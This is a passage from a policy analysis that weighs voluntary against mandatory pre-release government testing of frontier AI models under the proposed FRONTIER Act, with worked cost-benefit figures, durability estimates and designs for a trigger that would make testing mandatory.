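The largest gap is abroad, where a mandate would help less. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a developer includes companies in foreign commerce, so it could in principle apply to Z.ai or DeepSeek. But the United States would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets, and it could not recall model copies that people had already downloaded.

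Suppose the tenth of the risk that voluntary testing misses in the worked example all comes from foreign developers that a mandate can't reach either. The mandate's benefit then falls from $380 million to $342 million, and its net benefit from $105 million to $67 million, below the $102 million that voluntary testing still nets. An analyst should therefore count a mandate's benefits only for the developers it would actually bring in.

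The evidence on correction favors a mandate more, but it is incomplete. Developers have fixed some flaws quickly, but no published case shows a developer accepting months of delay because CAISI found a problem. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which suggests that competition makes expensive precautions the hardest to keep. Without a published correction rate, nobody outside the government can tell whether the example's 70 percent is roughly right.

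A mandate might not reach 95 percent either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but cannot block them, and developers may release a model if CAISI misses a deadline. The effectiveness of such a mandate would depend on CAISI's staff and tools. If CAISI finished in time for models that carried 70 percent of the risk, and the rest were released untested, the mandate in the example would prevent $266 million of losses a year, less than its $275 million cost.

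The FRONTIER Act would at least give someone clear authority to act on a bad result, but the secretary of commerce could still ignore a verifier's warning. According to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the July bill also gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. That could make it harder to learn that a company had hidden a problem from its verifier.

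### What survives a change of president

Programmes that depend on the executive branch can change quickly, as happened when CAISI halted publishing and Biden's safety terms for federal land ended. This matters because a programme's value depends on how long it lasts. If voluntary testing had a 10 percent chance of ending each year and a mandate had a 3 percent chance, then over ten years voluntary testing would operate for an average of 6.5 years and the mandate for 8.8. With the net benefits from the worked example and no discounting, voluntary testing would be worth about $664 million and the mandate about $919 million.

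These chances are assumptions. The mandate would also start later, and if it took three years to begin, its ten-year total would fall to about $672 million, almost the same as for voluntary testing. The government could do better by running the voluntary programme until the mandate was ready. With a two-year wait, this would be worth about $950 million.

Officials may not enforce a law, and agencies can postpone their own rules, as NHTSA has proposed to do with automatic emergency braking. The FRONTIER Act would partly protect against this by letting state attorneys general who opt in sue for the ordinary civil penalties even if the federal government did not, but only the secretary of commerce could issue an emergency order.

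Congress could also make a voluntary programme last longer without compelling developers to join. The draft Great American AI Act would have written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The House Science Committee has approved a bill that would do this for CAISI. If the main worry is that a president will close the center or stop it from publishing, a statute with secure funding and a duty to publish would address that more cheaply than a testing mandate.

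### What compulsion would cost

Trump's main argument against strict rules is competition with China. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they do not leave the United States far behind, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

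The direct cost of compliance is unlikely to determine whether a binding rule comes out ahead. In the worked example, the mandate costs developers $100 million a year more than voluntary testing. Split among five companies, that is $20 million each, or 0.04 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue.

Delay could matter more, and its effect depends on what the rule delays. In CAISI's assessment, the best Chinese model with public weights matched an American model from six months earlier. If American developers had to wait 30 days before every release, but could keep training and using their models internally, the lead in public products would shrink from six months to five and stay there. If they instead had to wait 30 days before using each model to build the next, the delays could add up to 120 days after four generations, or about two-thirds of the lead.

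That is an upper limit, because researchers could keep working with older models during the hold. But it means Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days poses a greater risk to the American lead than the audits in the FRONTIER Act. Lifland would accept some of this risk to gain time for a deal with China, while Trump's position would allow little of it.

The present arrangement also makes American AI companies less competitive. In August, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats complained to the administration about its "unpredictable approach", citing the order that took Anthropic's models offline. They warned that customers would turn to foreign models if the government could restrict American ones with little notice. In *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University said that price and the freedom to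 modify a model matter more than unpredictability to companies that choose Chinese AI, but agreed that unpredictability makes the problem worse.

A statute could reduce that cost. The July FRONTIER Act would let federal officials restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. The Commerce Department could no longer use an export control letter for that purpose, and a developer could demand a hearing and go to court. A cost-benefit comparison should count any arbitrary shutdowns a mandate would prevent as well as the delays it would cause.

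### A voluntary programme with a trigger

Congress could pass a law that keeps testing voluntary but makes it mandatory if participation or compliance falls below a set level. Developers would have a reason to cooperate, and the government would pay the extra cost of compulsion only if cooperation failed.

The Department of Transportation tried something similar in 1984. It ordered carmakers to phase in air bags or automatic seat belts, but promised to cancel the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat belt laws by April 1989. Many states passed laws, but too few met the department's criteria, so the requirement stayed in force.

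For frontier AI, a trigger based on participation would be crude because there are so few developers. If one of five leaves, participation drops from 100 to 80 percent, and a trigger set at 75 percent would not take effect. But if that company accounts for 40 percent of the risk, the share of risk covered drops to 60 percent. A trigger based on the share of risk covered would be better in principle, but officials would have to estimate each company's share, and companies would dispute the estimates.

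A different problem with a compliance trigger is that one year's results can be misleading. Suppose testers report 20 serious problems a year, and testing becomes mandatory if developers fix fewer than 70 percent of them. Companies that typically fix 80 percent would still fall below the threshold by chance in about 9 percent of years, while those that typically fix only 60 percent would meet it in about a quarter of years. Averaging over several years would reduce both errors, but a dangerous decline could continue for longer before testing became mandatory.

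The threat would also be too weak to get developers to make the most expensive repairs. In the worked example, avoiding the mandate is worth about $20 million a year to each of five developers. A company facing a $60 million repair would rather let the mandate take effect, and its four rivals would together lose $80 million a year because of a decision they did not make. Congress could instead bind only the company that refused, which would be fairer and give a stronger incentive. But no developer could then decline testing for long, so the scheme would in effect be a mandate.

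Some proposals use the danger of a particular model as the trigger. A confidential Anthropic draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk with almost the same figures. Even with numerical thresholds, officials would have to predict before a release whether the model could contribute to harm on that scale, because acting after the harm would be too late to prevent it.

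Whoever measures compliance could also come under pressure. CAISI relies on developers' goodwill for access, and a White House that opposed regulation might prefer a count that showed high compliance. The GAO, which works for Congress, could check the figures if the law gave it access to the test results.

The default also matters. If the duty begins only after the commerce secretary finds that voluntary testing has failed, a secretary who opposes regulation can prevent it by making no finding. Congress could reverse the default, as the Department of Transportation did in 1984, by making the duty take effect on a fixed date unless developers have met the target. The agency would need to have its rule ready by then, because if it started writing only after the voluntary programme failed, developers could release several more generations of models before any duty applied.
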